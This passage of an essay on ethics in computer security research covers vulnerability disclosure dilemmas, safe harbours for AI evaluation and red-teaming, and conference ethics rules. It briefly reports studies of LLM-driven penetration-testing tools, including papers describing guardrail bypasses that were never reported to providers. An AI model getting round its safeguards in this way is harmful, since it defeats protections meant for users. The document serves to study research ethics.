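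In D6, the flaw is the last part of a student's doctoral thesis. If her advisor notifies the company, she must either give up a job offer and spend another year or two on a new project, or leave without her degree. A consequentialist can't let that outweigh the savings of 4.5 million people. The advisor does owe the student special support, but that duty hardly seems to extend to exposing millions of strangers to theft. More plausibly, she shouldn't bear the loss alone, and the university owes her money and time to finish. Her department has also told the advisor that the decision is his, not hers. That seems wrong, because it is her work and her career, and she might well choose to protect the users if asked.

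The attack in D7 would reveal the names of people who share the images and what they shared. Some consequentialists might welcome that as a deterrent, but the names would go to attackers rather than courts, and some accounts may belong to impostors who used a stranger's name and email address. The offenders have a right not to be blackmailed, even though they have no right to hide from the police. The people in the images have the strongest claims, and neither a repair nor an attack would remove their images. Reporting the service to the police, or to an organisation that helps such victims, would help them more than either option in the scenario.

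### Publishing without agreement or without notice

If a vendor has had notice and a fair amount of time, researchers don't need its agreement to publish. Publishing without notice is much harder to defend, because it removes the vendor's chance to protect users. Researchers need good evidence that notice itself would leave users less safe, and the prospect of a lawsuit isn't enough by itself. In D5, a lawsuit would hurt the researchers, but users would still get their repair. In D2, it would also suppress the public warning that would make the company act. USENIX judges a delay in notice by whether it serves users or people in general, and the same test suits researchers who want to skip notice.

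Researchers should also have ruled out safer ways of giving notice. Kohno and colleagues mention anonymous reports and reports through a coordinator such as CERT/CC, but exclude both from their scenarios for simplicity. Allowing a third option changes even D2. Because the company in D2 starts work under public pressure, the researchers could announce through a coordinator that a serious flaw exists and withhold the details. If the company began its six-month repair at once, it would finish six months before the attackers were ready. The announcement would also tell attackers where to look, but users would be at risk only if attackers then found the flaw in under three months instead of nine. Unless the announcement makes the flaw that much easier to find, this plan is better than either of the original options.

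Publishing without notice is defensible in D2 as Kohno and colleagues describe it. In real cases, though, researchers almost never know that a vendor will both sue and do nothing about the problem, and there is usually someone else they can tell.

### How the law changes the choice

The three-year delay that Kohno and colleagues describe is hypothetical, but lawsuits have delayed real papers. Kohno and colleagues mention one lawsuit that kept a paper about a car immobiliser, an anti-theft device, out of the 2013 USENIX Security conference. The paper appeared as a supplement in 2015.

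AI researchers can also lose access to the system they study. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had, to their knowledge, suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator reproduced existing work. In the United States, a vendor might also sue under laws against unauthorised access to computers or against bypassing technical protections for copyrighted works. According to Longpre and colleagues, fear of suspension or legal action leads some researchers to choose safer topics or to share results only with close contacts. They based this on informal discussions with people who had gone ahead with their research, not with those who gave up out of fear, so they may have understated the effect.

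Researchers can be prosecuted or sued, and protection against one may not cover the other. In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged". It defined such research as testing designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security. The policy is addressed to prosecutors, so it doesn't stop a company from suing. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue, which would not stop a prosecutor. They noted that guaranteeing protection from criminal charges might require legislation, since a government can change a policy much more easily than a law.

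They propose a legal safe harbour and a technical one. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would treat good-faith research as authorised and waive any terms that prohibit it. Under the technical one, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an independent review of requests for access, and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. In return, researchers would test only what the policy covers, report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

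This would change the moral situation as well as the legal one. A researcher whose vendor has waived its terms breaks no promise by testing. Giving notice would also be less dangerous for her. Suppose the company in D2 had promised not to sue but still ignored private reports. The researchers could notify it, wait three months and publish. Attackers would be ready in month 6 and the repair in month 9, so users would face three months of attacks, the same as after immediate publication. Notice would leave users no worse off, and the company might respond better than expected.

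How well a safe harbour protects a researcher depends on who interprets it. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought removing that power was most important, because a company could use it to withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. After seeing an early draft of their proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety, though the scope remained ambiguous. These commitments are voluntary, so a researcher in 2026 still has to read each vendor's current policy. A vendor's promise also doesn't bind third-party developers. Under the proposed wording, the vendor would publicly confirm the researcher's good faith if somebody else sued her, which might help her but wouldn't end the lawsuit.

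Researchers who fear a lawsuit can try to report anonymously. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that only three allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database. Their own tool also allows them and can send one report to several organisations. However, a researcher who reports anonymously can't easily answer the vendor's questions or claim credit for the discovery.

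The term "safe harbor" has another meaning in AI policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it for conditional protections modelled on schemes that reduce penalties for organisations that find their own violations through audits, then promptly report and correct them. These protections would help an AI company that admits a fault, but not an outside researcher who exposes one.

### Four ways to settle a conflict

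Someone who ranks duties above benefits has a clear answer whenever the two conflict. Vendors and users can predict what she will do, and she can't talk herself out of a duty by imagining large benefits. The main weakness is that keeping a minor duty can then cause enormous harm, as respecting an absolute right to notice would in D2. She could give priority only to the most serious duties, but she would need a way to decide which those are. The ranking also doesn't settle conflicts between duties.

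Treating duties as pro tanto deals with D2 easily. The vendor's claim to notice still counts, but the safety of users outweighs it, and the researchers owe the vendor an explanation afterwards. The main weakness, as already noted, is that Ross's theory offers no formula for the weighing. Kohno and colleagues point out that morality requires people to treat like cases alike, which at least rules out some convenient answers. A researcher who lets users' safety override the vendor's claim in D2 must also let it override her own wish to publish in D5.

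The Menlo principles help researchers notice what a single ethical theory would miss. In the implant case, respect for persons favours disclosure and beneficence favours silence. But the principles aren't ranked, so researchers who apply them correctly may learn only that the principles conflict. USENIX asks authors in this position to explain how and why they made their decision, which lets readers criticise it but doesn't help the authors make it.

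Researchers can also hand the decision to a wider body, such as a regulator, an ethics committee or a group of the people affected. This takes it away from those who would gain from publishing, and it can give patients or applicants a say in what happens to them. Supporters of discourse ethics hold that people get as close to moral truth as they can when an inclusive discussion among equals approaches consensus. But such a discussion should in principle have no time limit, and attackers keep working while it goes on. Consulting all 85,000 patients would also reveal the flaw to them. The main weakness of handing over the decision is that the members of any body still need reasons for their votes. As Kohno and colleagues observe, they would have to use the same consequentialist and deontological arguments as the researchers.

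The most promising approach is to weigh pro tanto duties and have people with no stake in the result check the weights, because bias is the greatest danger in weighing and outsiders can reduce it. These reviewers can also be too cautious, since a committee may be blamed for a study that goes wrong but rarely for one that never happens. Davis and colleagues warn that attackers don't answer to ethics boards, and that defenders will fall behind if ethical rules prevent researchers from investigating certain risks. They want reviewers to consider harms to real people rather than "overblown hypothetical ones". Two good panels will sometimes disagree about the same study, and this approach offers no way to tell which is right.

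### Ethics modelling on an invented add-on

Researchers can use Kohno and colleagues' ethics modelling procedure to organise such a discussion. They list everyone a decision may affect and what each has at stake. For each option, they then write down the benefits and harms to each party and the rights they would respect or violate. They do this once assuming that no attacker appears and once assuming that one does.

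Suppose one developer runs an add-on that reminds 10,000 people to take their medicines. Researchers, using two accounts of their own, discover that anyone who knows a user's email address can read that user's list of medicines. They tell the developer, who replies that she needs 60 days to repair the flaw. The researchers could publicly advise users to leave the add-on, without explaining the flaw, or they could wait. They expect that a warning would lead 4,000 users to leave and delete their lists, and that 40 of these would fall ill from missed doses.

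| Affected party | Warn users now | Wait 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Users, no attacker | 40 fall ill; all who hear the warning can decide for themselves | Nobody falls ill; nobody can decide for themselves |
| Users, attacker | 40 fall ill; the attacker reads 6,000 lists | The attacker reads 10,000 lists, including those of people who would have left |
| Developer, no attacker | Loses customers, though she had a chance to respond | Keeps her customers and finishes the repair |
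| Developer, attacker | Loses customers, some of whom blame her for the theft | Loses customers who feel that she deceived them |
| Researchers, no attacker | Can publish an early paper | Must delay the paper |
| Researchers, attacker | May have helped the attacker | Kept silent while users were in danger |

Warning users limits an attacker to reading 6,000 lists instead of 10,000, but it may also make an attack more likely. If the chance of an attack is 10% with a warning and 2% without one, an average of 600 lists are stolen after a warning and 200 after waiting. The procedure doesn't require researchers to include such probabilities, and without them the table can easily mislead.

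Waiting therefore has better expected consequences, with 40 fewer illnesses and 400 fewer stolen lists. But it also means that 10,000 people keep entrusting their medical details to a service the researchers know is unsafe. A deontologist can say that those people have a right to decide whether to take that risk, even if many would decide badly. The researchers now know exactly what the conflict is, but the table doesn't settle it. Adding up the entries wouldn't help, because a stolen list appears both as a harm and as a violation of privacy, and a researcher could make either side longer by dividing one concern into several.

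However, listing what each party has at stake can suggest a better option. The developer might be able to switch off access by email address today, even if the full repair takes longer. The vendor could stop new users from joining and write privately to existing ones. If either measure removes the danger, the researchers no longer have to choose between safety and honesty. If neither is possible, waiting seems defensible, because the delay is short and users will eventually learn the truth. It would be less defensible if some users could lose their jobs or face violence when someone discovered what they were taking, and an average across the 200 lists would not show whether any of them belong to such users.

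Researchers benefit from publishing early, which they can do only if they warn users now. They should therefore be more suspicious of their arguments for warning than of their arguments for waiting.

### Choosing the theory that says yes

A researcher who wants to publish can pick the ethical theory that suits each case. She can disclose the implant's flaw because patients have a right to know, then study the stolen applications because the benefits outweigh the loss of privacy. Each argument is respectable, but if she judged the implant by benefits and the applications by rights, she could publish neither paper. In both cases she would also override the wishes of many of the people concerned, since most patients would rather not know about the flaw and many applicants want their data deleted.

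Kohno and colleagues acknowledge that in each of their three main dilemmas, someone could choose the outcome first and then find a theory to justify it. They advise researchers to state their interest in the result, perhaps in the paper itself. Readers can then look harder at the steps that favour that interest, but disclosure doesn't correct a biased judgement. Kohno and colleagues also encourage researchers to publish an analysis under each theory. This is more useful because the researcher has to set out the case against her own choice, though she can still understate it.

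Using different theories for different decisions isn't always a sign of bias. Iqbal and colleagues weighed benefits and harms when they decided to study plugins, but appealed to rights when they decided to notify OpenAI. This change is less suspicious than the one in the example because it gave them an additional obligation instead of allowing them to publish another paper. It doesn't prove they were impartial, since giving notice was already customary and probably only a small burden.

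A researcher who relies on rights in one case and on benefits in another should be able to name a difference between the cases that doesn't involve her own interests. She might say, for example, that patients can't make an informed choice without her, while employers and regulators could investigate the hiring system in other ways. She can test such a reason by asking whether she would still accept it if it meant giving up the paper. She could easily get the answer wrong, so she could also describe the case to a colleague without revealing which option she prefers or which one leads to a publication. The colleague may guess, but has no stake in the paper.

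## What do researchers and conferences do in practice?

Few researchers seem to follow Kohno and colleagues' recommendation to publish an analysis under each moral theory. In 2024, most papers at the leading security conferences contained no discussion of ethics, and some of those conferences have since begun to require one.

### What authors write about ethics

*Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) examines all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024: USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS. Of these, 839 papers (73%) contained nothing about ethics, 270 had a section on it, and 45 discussed it elsewhere in the text.

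Most of the 839 papers contained proofs, system designs or methods for finding flaws, and did not report particular flaws or involve studies of people. Many of their authors probably had few ethical issues to discuss, although a better method for finding flaws can also help attackers. Authors who studied people discussed ethics in 102 of 116 papers. Ethics discussions in technical papers were mostly about reporting flaws to the people responsible for them.

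Sri Ramulu and colleagues describe a lack of discussion of balancing harms and benefits in their summary, but their results list balancing or reducing risks as the most common theme from the Menlo Report, with 159 papers. Both can be true, because 159 is about half of the papers that discuss ethics but only 14% of the total. The 159 also include papers whose authors only reduced a risk or declared that their work did no harm, so fewer weighed harms against benefits. The plugin researchers' answer about sharing their list of attacks would presumably count too, although they named no harm that sharing might do.

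These counts cover one year and four conferences. Two or three researchers compared their judgements on the first 460 papers, but after that one person classified each paper, and the lead author checked a random 10%. The team may also have missed discussions that used unfamiliar wording. However, Hantke and colleagues got a similar result with a cruder method. They searched the same year's papers for terms such as "ethical considerations" and found them in 22.3%, compared with the 27% that Sri Ramulu's team found by reading.

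*On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe, 2025) looked at research closer to AI products, in which language models carry out penetration tests. These are attacks that a system's owner has authorised in order to find weaknesses. The first version covered 15 prototypes, and the papers on 13 of them mentioned ethics. An expanded version from 2026 covers 54 papers.

| What the authors reported | Share of the 54 papers |
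|---|---|
| A titled ethics section | 37% |
| A discussion of ethics elsewhere in the paper | 31% |
| That their work could be misused | 57% |
| Both harms and benefits | 44% |
| A weighing of the two and an explicit decision to go ahead | 7% |
| Protection for their own test environment | 91% |
| A concrete measure against misuse by others | 15% |

Almost all the authors made sure that their AI agent could not damage their own test environment, but very few described how to stop a criminal from using it on somebody else. The half who released their code or prompts acknowledged the danger of misuse more often than those who released nothing (70% against 44%). Withholding code can prevent misuse, but only 7% of all the authors said they withheld it for security reasons.

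Nine papers describe getting around a model's guardrails, the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests, but none reports that the model's provider was told. Only one paper revealed new vulnerabilities of the ordinary kind, and its authors did report them. Happe suggests that researchers have come to see a bypass as a by-product of their work and not as something to report. Providers may have encouraged this view, since several exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. But researchers on three other papers told providers about dangerous capabilities they had observed, so it was evidently possible to reach someone.

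Some of the nine teams may have sent an email without mentioning it. Happe accepts this and treats a missing statement as a gap in reporting, not as proof of misconduct. AI models also helped classify the papers, and people reviewed the disagreements, so an error that both made could have gone unnoticed.

### What an ethics section can and cannot show

Vendors and readers can check some of what authors write. If a team says it notified a vendor on 3 May, the vendor can deny it. Readers can also compare the ethics section with the rest of the paper. Happe describes a team who reported that their system let language models fully succeed at complex attacks in 5 of 10 test networks, and at least partly succeed in 9. In their ethics section, the team reassured readers that the system could do only limited harm because it had just five exploits. The two statements don't strictly contradict each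 other, but a reader who sees both will find the reassurance much less convincing.

Readers can't tell from a paper's ethics section whether its arguments guided the study or the researchers thought of them afterwards. One experienced reviewer told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that reviewers can't determine whether research was done ethically, only whether the authors "address the ethics issues in their write-up".

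Published papers also leave out studies that researchers abandoned or kept private. Sri Ramulu's team interviewed 24 security researchers, and several had dropped ideas on ethical grounds. One had wanted to replicate sophisticated attacks but saw no acceptable way to do it on a university network. Another had studied companies' questionable marketing claims but kept the findings private because publishing them, though they were true, would damage the businesses. Ethics had its largest effect in cases like these. The plugin researchers' account of the plugin they declined to publish is an unusual published record of such a decision.

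Most of the 24 judged ethics by consequences, balancing harm against good. Some also had limits they would not cross whatever the benefit. One would never mislead participants or skip their consent, because everybody has a right to know that they are in a study. But few worked from a stated theory, and most relied on instinct, experience and what their supervisors had taught them. A senior researcher who had helped to write some of the field's first ethics sections recalled reading a little philosophy and choosing the structure that matched the team's outlook. That is uncomfortably close to choosing a theory because it gives the answer the team wants, although a team that uses the same structure in every paper has less freedom to do this.

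The interviews are weak evidence about researchers in general. The team recruited through its own professional network, interviewed only people who had agreed to talk about ethics, and relied on their accounts of their own conduct, which people tend to describe favourably. The interviews do show that some researchers reason about ethics far more carefully than their papers reveal, so a thin ethics section is poor evidence that the researchers gave ethics little thought.

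Researchers could make their reasoning easier to check by recording it before a study begins. Hantke and colleagues mention proposals for security researchers to register their studies in advance, as medical researchers do. A dated plan listing the options a team had considered would show that the team did its reasoning before it had results. A public plan to test a particular chatbot could alert attackers, so the registry would have to keep the plan sealed until the paper appeared.

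### How conferences came to ask

Hantke and colleagues traced the conferences' rules through 99 calls for papers, 12 messages from conference chairs and 37 review forms. They also interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers between April 2025 and January 2026. They chose interviewees for variety, so the number who held an opinion is weak evidence of how common it is in the field.

In the 2000s, the committees that chose conference papers were small enough to meet in one room, and members raised ethical concerns as they went through the submissions. Many concerned botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and leaked personal data. USENIX Security added a single sentence on ethics to its call for papers in 2013, NDSS followed in 2015, and IEEE S&P and CCS in 2017. In 2022, IEEE S&P became the first of the four to refer authors to the Menlo Report, ten years after the report was published.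 The US Department of Homeland Security has since marked the report as archived and, according to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, has not replaced it.

IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees in 2022. Nine of Hantke's interviewees linked the growing attention to ethics to the "hypocrite commits" study, which IEEE S&P had accepted before the researchers withdrew it. One senior interviewee called that study only "a catalyst" and gave more weight to society's growing sensitivity to ethics. The growth in submissions also mattered, since they have more than doubled since 2020 and are now too many to discuss in one room.

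A committee of this kind usually sees a paper only if an ordinary reviewer flags it. One or two members then ask the authors questions and make a recommendation, and the conference chairs decide. This catches some problems, but a reviewer who cares mainly about the technical results may flag nothing. The outcome can also depend on where the authors submit. One interviewee had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

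In 2025, USENIX Security required every paper to discuss ethics. In its guidelines, USENIX names both consequentialist and deontological ethics and recommends Kohno and colleagues' paper as an introduction to them. Authors must consider ethics thoroughly and act ethically, but "precisely following the guidelines in this document is not required". If both kinds of reasoning support the same decision, USENIX suggests documenting both, since agreement gives readers more confidence. The guidelines also cover particular practices, including how soon to report a flaw.

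Many authors were unprepared for the new requirement. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected over 20% of papers in the first round of submissions, mainly because they lacked ethics sections. The figure presumably counts papers rejected without full review, a practice that interviewees complained about.

According to Davis and colleagues, USENIX Security required authors for 2026 to add a page analysing how their research and its publication might affect each stakeholder, meaning anyone with an interest in the outcome, or to justify a different approach. Hantke and colleagues list four questions from the 2026 guidelines, which cover the stakeholders, the impacts on them, measures to reduce harm, and the decision to proceed. In its 2027 call, the conference reportedly takes a milder line, strongly encouraging an ethics section and expecting routine work to need little analysis.

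CCS has relied more on its reviewers' judgement. It has no central ethics committee, and its track chairs handle problems in their own fields. For 2026, its organisers invited public comments on a draft of the rules. It is less clear what IEEE S&P requires. Happe lists it with USENIX Security as requiring a titled ethics section in 2026, while Hantke and colleagues name only USENIX Security. They may both be right, because the calls for papers that Hantke's team analysed end in 2025.

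NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors to complete a checklist. Several of Hantke's interviewees wanted security conferences to adopt something similar, with standard questions and space for explanation, so that authors would know what to cover and would be less likely to have a paper rejected over a formality. But Happe concludes from an earlier study of NeurIPS authors' broader impact statements that having a norm does not by itself make researchers deal with harm.

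### A guide to finding the people affected

Davis and colleagues wrote their 2025 guide for researchers who had to produce a stakeholder analysis and didn't know where to begin. Of the 13 kinds of stakeholder they list, five are typically direct, such as study participants and the research team, and eight are typically indirect, such as adversaries and public institutions. The guide also links common research methods to the people they usually affect. An interview study, for example, affects its participants first, while an analysis of published code affects the people who maintain the code and those who rely on it.

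They recommend making the list twice, once when the team sets its goals and again when it has worked out its methods in detail. The plugin study shows why the second list matters. If the researchers had planned only to read plugins' published files, they would have listed the plugins' developers and users. Once they decided to test plugins inside ChatGPT, OpenAI also became a direct stakeholder, because the tests would put load on its computers.

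The guide includes four worked examples, all from its authors' own papers to avoid seeming to blame anyone else. The best concerns interviews with 18 security practitioners about how their companies sign software so that customers can check where it came from. Some interviewees had no power over their employer's practices but could still get into trouble for revealing bad ones. A researcher who thought only about protecting the companies might have missed this risk.

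Two of the other examples are less encouraging. One study tests network software for small devices and the other evaluates a way of checking such software for errors. The guide describes two risks of each study in identical words, that attackers might exploit newly described flaws before anyone repairs them, and might use the researchers' tool to find more. The studies are similar, so the same risks may well apply to both. But if experts who are trying to set an example repeat themselves like this, a tired author the night before a deadline is likely to do worse. (The guide's authors acknowledge that ChatGPT composed much of their first draft.)

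Davis and colleagues claim to help only with the first step, which is naming the people affected. Researchers still have to analyse what is at stake, for instance through ethics modelling, and then make a decision.

### What a university ethics board can settle

Many universities have a board that reviews research on people, called an institutional review board in the United States. The board usually reviews a study before it starts, which is a great advantage over conference review. Some researchers told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that their board had suggested useful improvements or asked about things they had overlooked.

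However, a board may have no authority over the study. If it replies that a project does not involve human subjects, as the University of Minnesota's board did about the hypocrite commits, it means only that its rules don't apply, not that it finds the project acceptable. A board would probably have given the same answer about the plugin study, leaving the researchers without guidance on whether to name a developer or how long to wait before publishing.

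A board also relies mostly on what the researchers tell it, and one of Sri Ramulu's interviewees had seen authors supply as little information as possible to get an easy approval. Board members come from many disciplines, and the interviewees said that most boards lack the expertise to advise on technical studies. Even a well-informed board may apply a narrow standard. Another interviewee pointed out that approval in the United States shows compliance with the federal rules for funded research, but other security researchers may still judge the work unethical.

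USENIX tells authors that they must still consider ethics themselves after a review board approves their work, and that reviewers may still object. CCS takes a similar position for 2026. According to Hantke and colleagues, it doesn't strictly require approval but asks authors to reason beyond what a board would demand. Requiring approval from everyone would be unfair, since some researchers outside the United States and in industry have no board to ask. In nine of the 2024 papers on human subjects, the authors said they had wanted a review but had no access to one.

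Researchers who do have a review board should still consult it when their work might harm someone. They should give its objections more weight than its approval, because a board that knows little about chatbots can easily miss a subtle danger, and any problem it does notice is probably obvious.

### Should every paper need an ethics section?

Supporters of a compulsory ethics section argue that a voluntary one misses the people who need it most. One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees said that the worst problems occur in papers whose authors "don't realize that ethics is applicable". Such authors will not volunteer a section. More than half of the interviewees said that writing ethics sections helped them reflect on their research, and one had thought harder about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference. Published sections also give newcomers examples to learn from.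 Writing a section need not take much work, because authors get an extra page and those whose work raises no concerns can say so in a few lines.

Critics reply that researchers who are required to write an ethics section will write anything to fill it. Two junior researchers whom Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed mentioned copying wording from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared the requirement to complicated password rules, which made people less safe by leading them to reuse passwords. Six interviewees thought that some work, such as cryptography, needs no detailed discussion of ethics. One interviewee worried that readers will stop taking ethics sections seriously if every paper has one.

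Ethics sections can reasonably share some wording. Every team that interviews people, for example, may need the same sentence about storing recordings securely. Shared wording becomes a problem when a section would read the same whatever the researchers had done. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found a few papers whose authors said they had followed ethical guidelines without saying which ones. An invented example of a more specific statement is "We sent each server at most 40 requests and stopped if its replies slowed down." Another team could truthfully copy that sentence only if it had taken the same precautions.

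Nobody has yet shown whether compulsory ethics sections change what researchers do. The review of 1,154 papers covers 2024, before USENIX Security introduced its requirement, and most of the 54 papers on AI hacking tools predate the 2026 rules. Happe predicts that the rules will lead authors to document more harms without preventing many more, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by naming stakeholders and possible harms. Researchers could test this by repeating the count in a few years. If nearly all papers on AI hacking tools then have an ethics section, but the share with a concrete measure against misuse is still about 15%, the critics will have been largely right about this kind of research.

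Whether every paper should need an ethics section depends on how much time it takes to find each overlooked problem and how much harm that prevents. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 teams each submit a paper, and 20 of them have overlooked a serious problem. If every team spends three hours on an ethics section and half of the 20 notice their problem, finding those 10 problems takes 3,000 hours, or 300 hours each. If every team instead spends 15 minutes on screening questions, and only the 200 whose answers raise a concern write a full section, the total is 850 hours. If that reveals 8 problems, each takes about 106 hours to find. Finding the other two by making everyone write a section would take another 2,150 hours. That time would be well spent if one of those two studies was going to crash insulin pumps, but not if the worst outcome was annoying a server's owner.

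Hantke and colleagues recommend making ethics sections compulsory but letting authors claim a clearly defined exemption after answering questions such as the four from USENIX Security. But authors who don't realise that ethics applies to their work may claim the exemption in good faith. One interviewee suggested that ethics committees also examine a random sample of papers that nobody had flagged. Including exempt papers in that sample would catch some of these mistakes.

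Neither plan helps much if authors first see the questions when they submit. By then they have run the experiment, and the conference can prevent only the harm that publication would add. Three junior interviewees wanted to consult an ethics committee while they were still planning, but at least four senior ones thought committees lacked the capacity. Two of the senior researchers recalled an earlier service of this kind that closed because few people used it. The authors with the most serious problems may not have known they had anything to ask about. A conference could reach more of these authors by publishing its questions a year ahead and asking authors to state when they first answered them.
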